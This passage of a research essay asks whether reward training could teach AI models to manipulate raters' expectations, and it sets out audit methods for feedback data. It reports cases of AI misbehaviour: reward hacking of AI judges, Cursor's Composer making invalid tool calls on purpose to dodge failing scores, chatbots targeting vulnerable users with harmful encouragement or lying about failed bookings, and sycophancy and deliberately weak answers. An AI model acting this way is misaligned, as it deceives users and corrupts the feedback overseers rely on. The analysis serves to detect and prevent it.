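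Irrelevant context can have even larger effects on what models choose to do. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave eight models 24 everyday decisions, such as whether to check something once more before going ahead. Before each decision, the models read an account of things going badly or well that gave them no reason to change their answer. Accounts of failure made the models about 25 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose the less cautious option, and accounts of success made them about 25 points more likely to choose it. The largest single shift was nearly 50 points.

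This could be an expectation effect if reading about failures led the models to predict more of them. But the models were choosing actions, not rating work, so the result doesn't show whether a judge that had read about three failed patches would score the fourth more generously or more harshly.

Another test in the same research fits neither explanation. Five models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, and the researchers added reviews of features that weren't on the list, such as packaging. Praise for the wrong product made the models 19 points more likely to choose it, and criticism made them 17 points more likely. Drawing attention to the product seems to have mattered far more than the opinion. So an auditor can't assume that self-critical text will lower an AI judge's opinion, or that boastful text will raise it.

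A 2026 experiment by Sun and colleagues provides more direct evidence from both human and AI judges. Morabito and colleagues cite it as showing that expectation cues raise or lower evaluations regardless of actual quality. Most of this evidence supports assimilation, so with an AI judge it makes sense to look first for text that overstates the quality of the work. Tripathi and colleagues' finding that AI judges prefer assertive rewrites also supports this.

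### Who sets the expectation

In both main experiments, the researchers set the expectation before the session began, whereas a model managing expectations would do so during the session. The experiments are therefore evidence about whether expectations affect ratings, but not about whether a model's own remarks can change those expectations enough to matter.

A model's remark about itself could have less effect than the researchers' written description. Users may dismiss a boast as advertising or a disclaimer as boilerplate, but the participants had no obvious reason to doubt what the researchers told them.

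A model's forecast could also have more effect than a researcher's page, which describes a system in general. The model can comment on the exact bug in front of the user, just before she sees the result, and can adjust its forecast as the work goes on. If it has already found the fix, it can call the bug difficult with no risk of being wrong about the outcome.

Khadpe and colleagues came close to proposing such an experiment. In their survey of 80 people, interest in trying a system averaged 1.5 out of 5 for low-competence descriptions and 2.95 for high-competence ones. They therefore suggested, but didn't test, that designers advertise a capable system and have it lower expectations once the conversation starts, with a line such as "I'm still learning how to best respond to questions like yours".

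Their suggestion also shows why modesty might do less harm to a model's reward than to its developer's sales. A developer that advertises its system as a toddler loses customers, but a model that plays down its ability mid-conversation already has the user's attention. If the training data contain only conversations that users rated, the reward doesn't reflect the loss of people who never opened the chat, or of any who read the disclaimer and left without rating.

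Closing the gap would take an experiment in which the model itself gives users a randomly assigned forecast, while the work stays the same. After the forecast and before the result, researchers would ask users what they expect. After the result, they would collect the kind of rating that the developer uses for training.

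## Judge whether training would find and reinforce the behaviour

Even if such an experiment showed that a model's own forecasts move ratings, training would still have to teach the model to use them. No published study has shown a trained model managing its raters' expectations, so we have to rely on evidence from related behaviour in models and companies. That evidence suggests that training could make warnings or boasts more common than honesty requires, but is much less likely to produce deliberately weak early work.

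### What the policy already does

Training can reinforce only behaviour that the model already sometimes produces. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems, with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Such judges sometimes accept junk answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:", as correct. Before training, they multiplied how often the model produced each kind of junk by how often the judge accepted it. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of junk with the highest product took hold first in all 12, while the kind the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six.

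The policy naturally produced junk in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, so the researchers added examples of it to the policy's earlier training. Without those examples, the policy didn't learn to exploit the judge within 300 training steps.

Assistants already often warn that a fix might not work, or open by promising that it will, so nobody would need to plant disclaimers. If only one reply in a hundred contained such a line, these lines would still be about 90 times as common as all that junk combined.

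Weak first answers are common too, though by accident, so training would only have to favour them and the policy wouldn't have to plan anything. But a worse first answer gets a lower reward, and the interview evidence suggests that the next answer recovers only a quarter to a half of the loss. Training would also have to make first answers worse without making later ones worse, which is a much more complicated change than adding a sentence because both draw on the same skills.

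A behaviour that is common before training doesn't always spread quickly. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs in which models could cheat on coding tasks, and recorded when a model first cheated in at least half of its attempts. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point. The timing changed with the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task, and it also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. An auditor who counts disclaimers before training therefore learns whether the behaviour could spread, but not how soon.

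### How large the payoff must be

Suppose a warning adds a tenth of a star to the average rating, while ratings of similar work vary with a standard deviation of one star. Let p be the share of replies that contain a warning, b the warning's payoff and s the standard deviation. For the payoff to be twice its standard error, the developer needs about

N = 4s² / (b²p(1 − p))

ratings. Training doesn't run this test, but the same noise affects its updates.

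The effect of training also depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. If a warning adds the same payoff b everywhere and is unrelated to the quality of the work, full training multiplies the odds that a reply contains a warning by e^(b/β). The table divides the stars by five to put the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so b is 0.02 in this formula.

| Share of replies with the warning at first | Ratings needed | Final share, strong penalty (β = 0.1) | Final share, weak penalty (β = 0.01) |
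|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 4,400 | 12% | 45% |
| 0.1% | about 400,000 | 0.12% | 0.7% |

A small gain in reward can therefore lead a model to use a common phrase regularly, while a rare phrase stays rare. Without a penalty, as in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the formula allows either phrase to spread to every reply.

Lowering expectations probably gains the most reward on difficult tasks. All the exploitation that Lyu and colleagues saw happened on problems that the policy could rarely solve. On those problems, a trick that got past the judge was often the only success in its group, so it received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have received on easy problems. Unlike that junk, a warning doesn't replace the work, but in the toy rating rule, too, lowering the expectation gains more when the work falls short of it. An honest assistant should also warn most on difficult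 tasks, so it is hard to tell a learned habit from good calibration by counting warnings.

### Whether credit reaches earlier turns

A warning given several turns before the patch gets none of the patch's reward unless training passes that reward back to earlier turns. Baldo and colleagues tested a method that does this with their counselling model. The model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and training reinforced all of them according to their average score. As with training on single replies, the reward kept rising while an outside measure of counselling quality rose and then fell. Many of the same habits also appeared, such as stacking several questions into one.

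Training can therefore reinforce a common habit even when the reward is spread over several turns. But the habits in the experiment could earn reward in the same reply they appeared in. A weak start has to lose reward in one turn and earn it back in a later one, and the experiment doesn't show that training can find such a strategy.

In 2024, Williams and colleagues looked for longer strategies by extending training to as many as ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attributed this to their training method and expected better methods to make manipulation more effective. Training over many turns has since become common, so their result is only weak evidence that models trained today won't learn longer strategies.

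Conversation records contain a pattern that could reward weak starts. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, studied about 2,100 conversations that people had rated for satisfaction. Satisfaction was highest when a poor start led into a stable conversation, and lowest when a strong start gave way to an erratic conversation, which they call a "broken promise".

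That looks like contrast, but the measure is indirect. A "poor start" means that the first reply was far in meaning from the user's first message, according to a numerical representation of the text. Nobody asked users what they expected, and the conversations weren't randomly assigned a good or bad start. People who stayed after a poor first reply may have been more patient. Each extra turn went with a fall of about 0.08 points on the five-point satisfaction scale, so a wasted turn probably lowers satisfaction.

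Gooding and Grefenstette propose using such patterns as a reward. Their reward model, which was given the shape of a conversation but none of its words, picked the more satisfying of two conversations 68% of the time. They didn't train a policy on it, but a developer who did would directly reward recovery from a poor start, whether or not any user's standard had changed.

### What Composer learned to avoid

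Cursor's Composer shows that a model trained on the responses of real users can learn to avoid bad scores. Jackson and colleagues describe two ways it did so. At first, Cursor discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

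The other way was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but its reward function never gave Composer a reason to stop asking. The share of replies containing edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward.

Neither behaviour shifts the user's standard. The broken call keeps a low rating out of the training data, and the clarifying question postpones work that might have received one. When the programmer gets her patch, she may judge it as strictly as before. A question might make her think the job is harder than it looked, but Cursor reports nothing about what users expected.

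Still, Composer had to distinguish tasks it would probably fail from those it would probably complete. A policy that can do this could also place its warnings where they increase its reward most. But it could use the same ability to give honest warnings, so the ability alone doesn't prove that it is managing raters' expectations.

### Satisfaction left over from earlier turns

A reward model could reinforce expectation management even when users judge each reply on its merits. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. The team built models to predict how users would respond to a reply, such as whether they would keep chatting or give a thumbs up. These models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns and too little on the latest reply. Users also tended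 to give a thumbs up when a conversation was ending with thanks and good nights, so the signal favoured pleasantries.

Suppose an assistant tells the programmer that her bug may not be fixable, then gets half of it working, and she writes "thank goodness". A reward model with Meta's problem would score the next reply higher because she sounds relieved. If training also credits that score to earlier replies, it reinforces the warning that produced the relief. Pleasantries are an easier way to lower expectations. An assistant that signs off with "glad we cracked such a nasty bug" sounds friendly and also suggests, after the fact, that she should have expected less.

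The same problem works against giving deliberately weak answers early on. A user's annoyance at a bad first answer would lower the scores of later replies.

Meta's training gave the model little chance to learn to raise its reward through earlier turns. It took a fixed piece of conversation and trained only the final reply, so any bonus for earlier satisfaction was the same for every alternative reply and couldn't favour one over another. Nie and colleagues also judged the user-signal models too easy to exploit for direct use in reinforcement learning. They used two of them only to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning, and took their main reward from annotators' preferences. A model could learn to raise its reward through earlier turns if a developer trained it on whole conversations using a user signal as the reward.

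An audit also can't treat an increase in warnings during training as proof that raters rewarded them. Meta's team removed emojis from all of the reward model's inputs, yet the policy's average rose from 0.2 emojis per reply to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns, and warnings could spread in the same way.

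### From simulated users to GPT-4o

Training can teach a model to treat users differently depending on what they reward. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on conversations with simulated users in therapy-like settings. Some users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage the harmful behaviour in them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on widely used tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

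If training can find and reinforce behaviour that only 2% of users reward, it could reinforce warnings even if they don't raise the average rater's score. Some raters may reward modesty and others confidence, and a model that could tell them apart might warn the first group and boast to the second. The two effects could cancel out in the overall figures. A model has less opportunity to do this with paid annotators, because it usually learns nothing about the person who will rate it.

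Williams and colleagues also tried filtering the training data with a second model that rejected harmful conversations. In the booking experiment, this stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

Follow-up research by Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, examined what happens when the model can't see what users want. They trained a model on simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. For every ten-point rise in the share of validation-seeking users in training, the model cleared posters whom the forum had blamed about three to four percentage points more often. Asking for honesty hardly helped, as the rise was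 11 points for posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 for those who asked for nothing.

In the 2024 experiments, when users stated their goals during training, the model mostly targeted those who wanted validation. By analogy, a model that can't tell which raters reward modesty would become more modest with everyone, including users who want a straight forecast.

Most of the effect remained when Zhang and colleagues replaced the user's emotional reaction with a second model's rating of the whole dialogue and hid the user's goal from that model. This was probably because the second model could still read how the user reacted. An AI judge that reads a programmer's relief could likewise let her lowered expectations affect its rating.

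Training can also raise expectations. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had models write sales pitches for real products and trained them on the pitches that simulated customers preferred. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose in both models, from 0.9% to as much as 1.4% in one and from 2.3% to as much as 2.6% in the other. When real people compared the second model's pitches from before and after training, they preferred the later ones 56% of the time.

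These increases are small and only loosely linked to sales. The model with the larger increase in misrepresentation barely improved its sales. More importantly, the customers never received the product, so it couldn't disappoint them. The experiment shows what may happen to promises when the rating comes before the result, as it does when a user gives a thumbs up to code she hasn't run.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how a flattering model can get through a developer's checks. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. The case doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, because OpenAI made several other changes at the same time.

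A model that managed expectations could pass the same checks, because its users would be satisfied. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In a longer account, it added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when user comparisons look good. These steps address flattery, but they wouldn't necessarily catch a model that calls every bug difficult.

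### Companies that guide forecasts down

Company managers have faced a similar incentive for decades. Analysts publish forecasts of a company's earnings, and investors judge the results against them. Managers can influence these forecasts through public guidance. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) found that analysts tend to start with forecasts that are too high and lower them to a level the company can beat. The pattern was strongest where the company or its insiders sold shares after the earnings announcement, and so had the most to gain from a high share price.

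*The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations* (Bartov, Givoly and Hayn, 2002) compared companies with similar earnings news over a whole quarter. Those that met or beat the final forecast had share returns almost 3% higher over the quarter than those that missed it. The premium persisted, though it was somewhat smaller, when companies had probably met the target by managing forecasts or earnings.

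This resembles the example of the programmer's two assistants. The total news is the same, but one company disappoints investors early and pleases them at the end, while the other does the reverse. The premium has some basis, because companies that beat forecasts also tended to perform better later. Investors may reasonably see narrowly beating a forecast as a good sign, just as a user may learn something from an assistant's warning.

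Managers also have advantages that a policy lacks. They understand the incentive, know more about their company's earnings than analysts do and can plan over a whole quarter. Training would have to produce the same behaviour through many small updates. The precedent shows that experienced judges with money at stake can keep rewarding managed expectations, but it doesn't show that training will find the strategy.

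### Reasons it may not happen

User feedback is noisy. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer needs large batches of data before training on it makes progress, and a difference of a tenth of a star could easily get lost in the noise. But noise protects less against common phrases than against rare strategies, because large products collect enough feedback to average out much of the noise, though not any bias that raters share. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when users would give a "love" reaction. Across ten past updates of the policy, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of these reactions. Used alone, however, the score would give too much weight to positive tone, according to the paper.

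Many interactions are too short for a long strategy. Cursor usually gets a user's response within an hour of suggesting an edit, which leaves little time for the user to form an expectation or for the model to benefit from a weak start. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents work for hours in the background and users judge only the finished result. Cursor would then receive fewer ratings, but each would cover more of what the model said about its own progress.

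Users may also dislike hedging. Meta found that people often withheld a thumbs up from early clarifying replies and gave it to the concrete answer that followed, so its model of thumbs-up ratings scored long answers higher than questions. A user who wants her bug fixed may also dislike a paragraph about how hard it is to fix. This is a good reason to doubt that training would produce ever more disclaimers, but a weaker reason to dismiss expectation management, since the same users might reward an assistant for sounding more certain than it should.

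Jackson and colleagues argue more broadly that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done, and that each attempt to exploit the reward becomes a kind of bug report. That worked for the clarifying questions, which left users without edits and showed up in the monitoring. But a user whose expectations have fallen is pleased, so she has nothing to report. Some measures would still reveal the behaviour. In one comparison, a new version of Composer had 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and 2.3% more of its edits stayed in the codebase. Lower expectations could produce the first improvement without any better code, but they would affect the second less, because even a satisfied programmer eventually removes a patch that doesn't work.

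Training may also find easier tricks first. Flattery and confident formatting are common and may earn more reward than a forecast. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the first trick to take hold usually kept others rare, although one that the judge accepted more often sometimes replaced it later. Those tricks competed because each took up a whole answer, whereas a warning can appear in the same reply as a compliment and a working patch. In the counselling model trained by Baldo and colleagues, for example, the average reply at the end of training contained more than four of the habits that their system had flagged.

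## Test feedback data for reference effects

How far a warning spreads in training depends partly on how much it raises the rating, which a developer can measure in its own feedback data. But most feedback logs lack some of the information needed, and several ordinary rater habits can look just like the effect of a reference point.

### What to log

For each rating, an auditor needs to know:

- who gave it
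- its place in the session, and when the output appeared and the rater responded
- everything she had seen in the session by then, including forecasts and outputs she didn't rate
- which version of the model wrote each output
- whether she changed the rating later
- ideally, how good she expected the output to be just before she saw it

The last entry requires asking the programmer one extra question, on the scale she already uses. The question could affect her rating, since a programmer who has just typed that she expects a 4 is more likely to notice that she got a 6. An auditor can check for this by asking the question before a random half of the outputs and comparing the ratings of the two halves.

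According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose audit framework deals with raters under strain, the preference datasets outsiders see often include timestamps and sometimes rater identifiers. They usually lack what each rater had seen before, how long she had been working and when she took breaks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

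The framework includes stand-ins for some of the missing information. Timestamps give the length of a session and the gaps between ratings, and the share of distressing prompts among a rater's recent items approximates her exposure. For reference effects, the average quality of her recent items could approximate her reference point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would look for preferences that drift during a session or jump on a particular date, and for raters who shift together after a change in the instructions. Drift that remains after controlling for topic, model version and instructions would strengthen their hypothesis, while stable preferences would weaken it. These tests don't require an experiment, but they can't identify the cause of a drift.

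### The main regression

With a fuller log, the auditor can estimate

Rₜ = a + bQₜ + cQₜ₋₁ + dt + error

Here Rₜ is the rating of the t-th output in a session, Qₜ is that output's quality and Qₜ₋₁ is the quality of the previous output.

| Coefficient | What it measures | What its sign means |
|---|---|---|
| a | The baseline rating | Nothing by itself |
| b | The effect of the output's own quality | Should be positive; near zero, the ratings or the quality scores are mostly noise |
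| c | The effect of the previous output's quality | Negative for contrast, positive for assimilation |
| d | Drift over the session | Positive if ratings rise with position, negative if they fall |

The quality scores must come from people outside the session, an approach borrowed from the interview study by Radbruch and Schiprowski. If the auditor used the rater's own previous rating instead, a generous mood would raise both ratings and look like assimilation. Outside raters need enough context to understand the output, such as the bug report and the current code. They shouldn't see the model's forecasts or earlier answers, which could shift their standard too. For code, the share of hidden tests that a patch passes may replace the outside raters' scores.

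Radbruch and Schiprowski also checked that their outside scores were independent. An evaluator's characteristics, such as her gender, predicted the ratings she gave but not the ratings others gave the same candidates. An auditor can run the same check using raters' leniency. If outputs seen by lenient raters also get higher outside scores, either those raters received better outputs or the scores aren't independent.

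The ratio of c to b is more informative than c alone, because noise in the quality scores shrinks both. When Radbruch and Schiprowski tried different measures of quality, the effect of the previous candidate's quality stayed between 18% and 28% of the effect of the candidate's own quality in the grant interviews, and between 42% and 53% in hiring.

Pairwise comparisons need a different version of the test. The outcome is whether the rater chose output A over output B, and the quality term is the difference in quality between them. Since both outputs share whatever came before them, the term to test is whether A contains a warning or a promise that B lacks.

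### Other causes of the same pattern

Raters who are still learning how to use the scale can produce a negative c. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) showed 50 online workers ten circles each, one at a time, and asked them to rank each circle by size among the ten. Everyone saw the same five large circles last. Workers who had started with five small circles gave the large ones an average of 8.99 out of 10. Workers who had started with the same large circles gave them 6.78.

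The instructions may explain this apparently strong contrast, because they told workers to grade on a curve, and a large circle does rank lower in a pool of large circles. A rater who thinks she should use the whole scale might treat patches the same way without feeling disappointed. To check for this, the auditor can show raters an example of each score before the session, drop the first few ratings and add the average quality of all earlier outputs to the regression. Someone learning the scale should give every earlier output roughly equal weight, so the previous one shouldn't have extra influence. If raters learn the scale this way, a model could still gain from weak early work, but better examples for raters might be enough to prevent that.

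Learning the scale can reverse the order of two scores. In another of Wang and Pananjady's experiments, 50 workers saw the smallest of five circles first, then three large ones, then the second smallest. Half of them correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had not scored it higher. A developer who builds comparison pairs from separate scores could therefore record the wrong winner.

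Fatigue is more likely to look like assimilation, because a tired rater may repeat her last answer. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three annotators across successive batches of text. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and the trend was clear for two of the three. Long runs became more common in the same batches where agreement between annotators fell most steeply.

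An auditor can check run lengths and response times, and estimate a separate effect for each position in case ratings don't drift in a straight line. It also helps to estimate b separately for the start, middle and end of the session, since b should rise while raters are learning the scale and fall as they tire. Fatigue can also hide real contrast, so a c near zero from long sessions is weak evidence that there is no contrast.

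The gambler's fallacy can also make c negative. The auditor can test for it by checking whether the effect is stronger after a streak, as in the interview study, or more directly by using logged expectations. If the previous patch has raised the rater's standard, she should expect more from the next one and then feel let down. If she believes good and bad patches alternate, she should expect less after a good patch and rate the next one accordingly. If her rating changes but her expectation doesn't, the contrast is probably in how she perceives the output.

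#### Problems with averages

Auditors often subtract each rater's average from her ratings to remove differences in leniency. This creates false contrast when the average comes from a few ratings, because one high rating raises the average and makes the others look low. If a rater gives T unrelated ratings, regressing each adjusted rating on the previous one gives an expected coefficient of about −1/(T − 1). That is −0.5 for three ratings, −0.09 for twelve and −0.01 for a hundred.

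Using outside quality scores instead of previous ratings avoids most of this problem. Researchers can also estimate a rater's leniency from other sessions. In the hiring data, where evaluators saw at most three candidates a day, Radbruch and Schiprowski estimated it from each evaluator's other decisions over the whole year.

Closed batches have a similar problem. The outputs that could come before a good output are, on average, slightly worse than the whole batch, because the batch average includes the good output itself. Adding the average quality of the other outputs to the regression corrects for this.

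Shuffling shows how much of c comes from such arithmetic. The auditor shuffles the recorded order within every session, keeping each rating attached to its output, then re-estimates the regression, and repeats both steps several hundred times. The shuffled estimates should centre on zero. If they centre on −0.03 and the real order gives −0.08, only the difference of −0.05 is evidence that order matters.

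#### Turns that change later turns

An earlier answer in a conversation can change the quality of a later one. If the quality scores don't fully measure that change, the unmeasured part looks like assimilation when a good answer leads to another good one, and like contrast when a failure leads to a better answer.

To check, the auditor can replace the rating with the outside quality score and see whether the previous output's quality predicts the current output's score. Radbruch and Schiprowski found no such link, as expected when the order of candidates is close to random. But the quality of successive turns about one bug will often be linked. Controlling for the later turn's quality removes only part of this problem because the scores are noisy. The regression is therefore much more trustworthy for separate items in random order than for conversations.

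#### A placebo test with the next item

The next output can't affect a rating given before the rater sees it, so if the auditor adds Qₜ₊₁ to the regression, its coefficient should be close to zero. If it isn't, the order may not be random, or some other problem may be affecting c as well.

The test works only if raters can't go back and change their ratings. The interviewers could change theirs, so later candidates also affected the ratings, though the previous candidate had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate. A developer can avoid this by locking each rating or keeping the first one entered.

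The test also fails in conversations, even with locked ratings. A user who dislikes an answer writes a different follow-up, which can change the quality of the next answer.

### Keep the final output fixed

An experiment avoids most of these problems. Every rater sees exactly the same final output, and chance decides what comes before it.

| What varies before the same patch | What a difference in ratings measures |
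|---|---|
| A strong or a weak answer to an earlier task | The effect of early quality |
| "This may not be fixable" or no forecast | The effect of a warning |
| A promise of a quick fix or no forecast | The effect of a promise |

As in the experiment proposed earlier, raters should use the developer's own rating form, and some should say what they expect before they see the patch. If the warning doesn't change their expectations, raters aren't taking it in or don't believe it. If it changes expectations but not ratings, expectations don't matter much for this kind of output.

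The final output has to be self-contained, so that it means the same thing and works equally well whatever came before. Suitable outputs include a complete patch for a specified version of the code, a translation, a summary of an attached document and an answer to a factual question. Unsuitable ones include a correction to the previous patch and any answer that says "as I mentioned" or relies on something the user said earlier. To check this, the auditor can run the same tests on code under every condition and ask outside raters, who see only the task and the output, whether text makes sense.

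A weak earlier answer can lower both the rater's standard and her trust in the assistant, so the experiment measures the combined effect, which is what matters for reward. To separate the two, the auditor can tell some raters that a different assistant wrote the earlier answer. For those raters, the contrast effect should remain, but much of the loss of trust should disappear.

The developer should also run its reward model on the same conversations. This takes little effort and could show whether the model scores an answer higher because of satisfaction left over from earlier turns. For pairwise feedback, the auditor can add a warning to one of two fixed outputs at random and count how often the warning changes which output wins.

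### Show the same output twice

Hidden repeats are easier to add to an existing process. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two researchers label 1,000 uses of "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate, with an option for unsure. The items came in two batches, each in random order. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers, and the researchers labelled them again without seeing their first answers.

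One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats (76%) and the other to 67 (84%). Few labels changed to or from "annoying". But the second annotator found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no clear trend within either batch. A developer that released a new model between the two batches could have mistaken this change for an effect of the model. Repeats within one batch can't detect a jump between batches, so annotators should also relabel some items in later sessions.

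Zamaraeva and colleagues used repeats to measure drift, but repeats can also test for reference effects. Suppose a rater scores the same patch twice, once after an excellent answer and once after a poor one. Her leniency and the patch's quality are the same both times, so they cancel when the auditor subtracts one rating from the other:

R₂ − R₁ = drift + c(P₂ − P₁)

P₁ and P₂ are the outside quality scores of whatever came just before each showing. Contrast again makes c negative. Whether the good or the poor predecessor comes first should be random, or drift could look like contrast. The two showings should also be far enough apart that she doesn't recognise the patch.

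People disagree with themselves often enough that a few repeated ratings will reveal little about reference effects. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They attribute this to the annotator having no real preference about such a greeting, which is plausible, but what the annotator had just read could also have contributed.

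If raters are inconsistent because the previous item affects them strongly, discarding them before running any tests hides the effect the auditor is looking for. It can also change other results. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Restricting the analysis to clear preferences could also hide the effect, because expectations probably influence close calls most.

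### How many ratings are enough

Suppose the auditor standardises the ratings and quality scores, so that each has a standard deviation of 1. With N independent ratings, the standard error of c is then about 1/√N, provided that the predictors are nearly uncorrelated and explain little of the variation. To detect an effect with 80% power at the 5% level, c has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the power). The number of ratings needed is therefore

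N = (2.8/c)²

| Size of c | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.09, as in the grant interviews | about 970 |
| 0.05 | 3,136 |
| 0.02 | 19,600 |

Noise in the outside scores raises the number of ratings the auditor needs. If half of the variation in the scores is noise, a true effect of 0.05 appears as about 0.035, and the auditor needs about 6,300 ratings. Scoring each output several times may be cheaper than collecting twice as many ratings.

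In a fixed-output experiment with two equal groups, 3,136 ratings in total are enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, about what the chatbot descriptions produced in the travel experiment, requires only about 125 ratings in total.

#### What clustering changes

These figures assume that ratings are independent, but ratings from one person tend to be alike. The effect on sample size depends on the design. If each rater sees only one version of the experiment, the auditor must multiply the sample by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per rater and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten ratings each and a correlation of 0.1, the sample of 3,136 grows to about 5,960. Giving every rater both versions, on different outputs, removes most of this increase because each rater's general leniency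 cancels out.

Leniency matters less in the regression too, because each rater sees good and bad outputs in random order. But raters may differ in how strongly they react to the previous output. Suppose the average coefficient is 0.05 and individual raters' true coefficients vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. If 32 raters give 98 ratings each, still 3,136 in total, this variation lowers the chance of detecting the average effect from 80% to about 50%.

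Doubling the number of raters to 64, with 98 ratings each, restores 80% power but requires about 6,300 ratings. About 190 raters giving 20 ratings each would achieve the same power with only 3,800. Adding raters is therefore a more efficient way to increase power than lengthening sessions. The auditor should also cluster standard errors by rater.

Raters can also resemble each other because they share an employer, instructions or a schedule. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters. Clustering makes a shared bias harder to measure precisely but doesn't reduce it, and more ratings from the same groups won't average it out.

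### Raters' reference points and the model's behaviour

A negative c, or a lower rating after a promise, is evidence that earlier outputs or forecasts can change the standard raters use to judge outputs. It isn't evidence that the policy has learned to do this, because raters could show the same pattern with human-written answers in random order, or with a model that had never trained on their ratings.

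Honest warnings come mostly on hard bugs, and users are especially grateful when those are fixed, so a link between warnings and high ratings in ordinary logs doesn't show exploitation either. Even if the fixed-output experiment shows that a warning raises ratings by itself, it measures only how much a policy could gain from warnings, not whether the policy has learned to exploit them.

Checking the reward model against held-out ratings won't reveal reference effects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if those ratings come from the same affected raters, a reward model that has learned the raters' bias will still agree with them.

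Their framework has the opposite limitation when applied to models. One of its five predictions is that raters should increasingly prefer unconditional reassurance the longer they work with distressing material. The other four are about models' answers, for example that reassurance should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness. The protocol samples at least five answers to each of 200 prompts and measures features such as how soon an answer offers reassurance. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that differences between models wouldn't show that the raters' state caused them, because the models could also differ in training data, objectives or system prompts. Similarly, an auditor who finds many warnings in a model's answers can't tell whether the ratings caused them without comparing the model before and after it trained on those ratings.

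## Test the model for strategic expectation-setting

To find out whether a model has learned to exploit its raters' expectations, an auditor has to examine the model's forecasts and early answers and how they changed during training.

An honest forecast is as accurate as the model can make it and helps the user decide what to do. A programmer who hears that her bug will probably take days to fix might call a colleague or move a deadline. A strategic forecast is biased in the direction that raises ratings. The two can use identical words, and an honest forecast can turn out wrong, so it's rarely possible to tell them apart from a single conversation. "Strategic" refers to the bias and its cause in training, and doesn't imply intent on the model's part.

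### What the developers' own rules require

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Claude should avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, and avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis or "technically true statements". A model that says "This may not be fixable" when it has good reason to expect a fix breaks this rule, even though the statement is technically true of almost any bug. The constitution also rules out deceptive sandbagging, which means intentionally giving a worse response "while implying that this is the best it can do". That would cover deliberately weak early work.

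In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to be forthright about their confidence and capabilities, and to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

A rater who judges results against her expectations would reverse the first two, because a working patch pleases her more after a warning. Rules and ratings therefore conflict most clearly when the model succeeds, so an auditor should pay particular attention to warnings that come before good work.

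### How well models predict their own success

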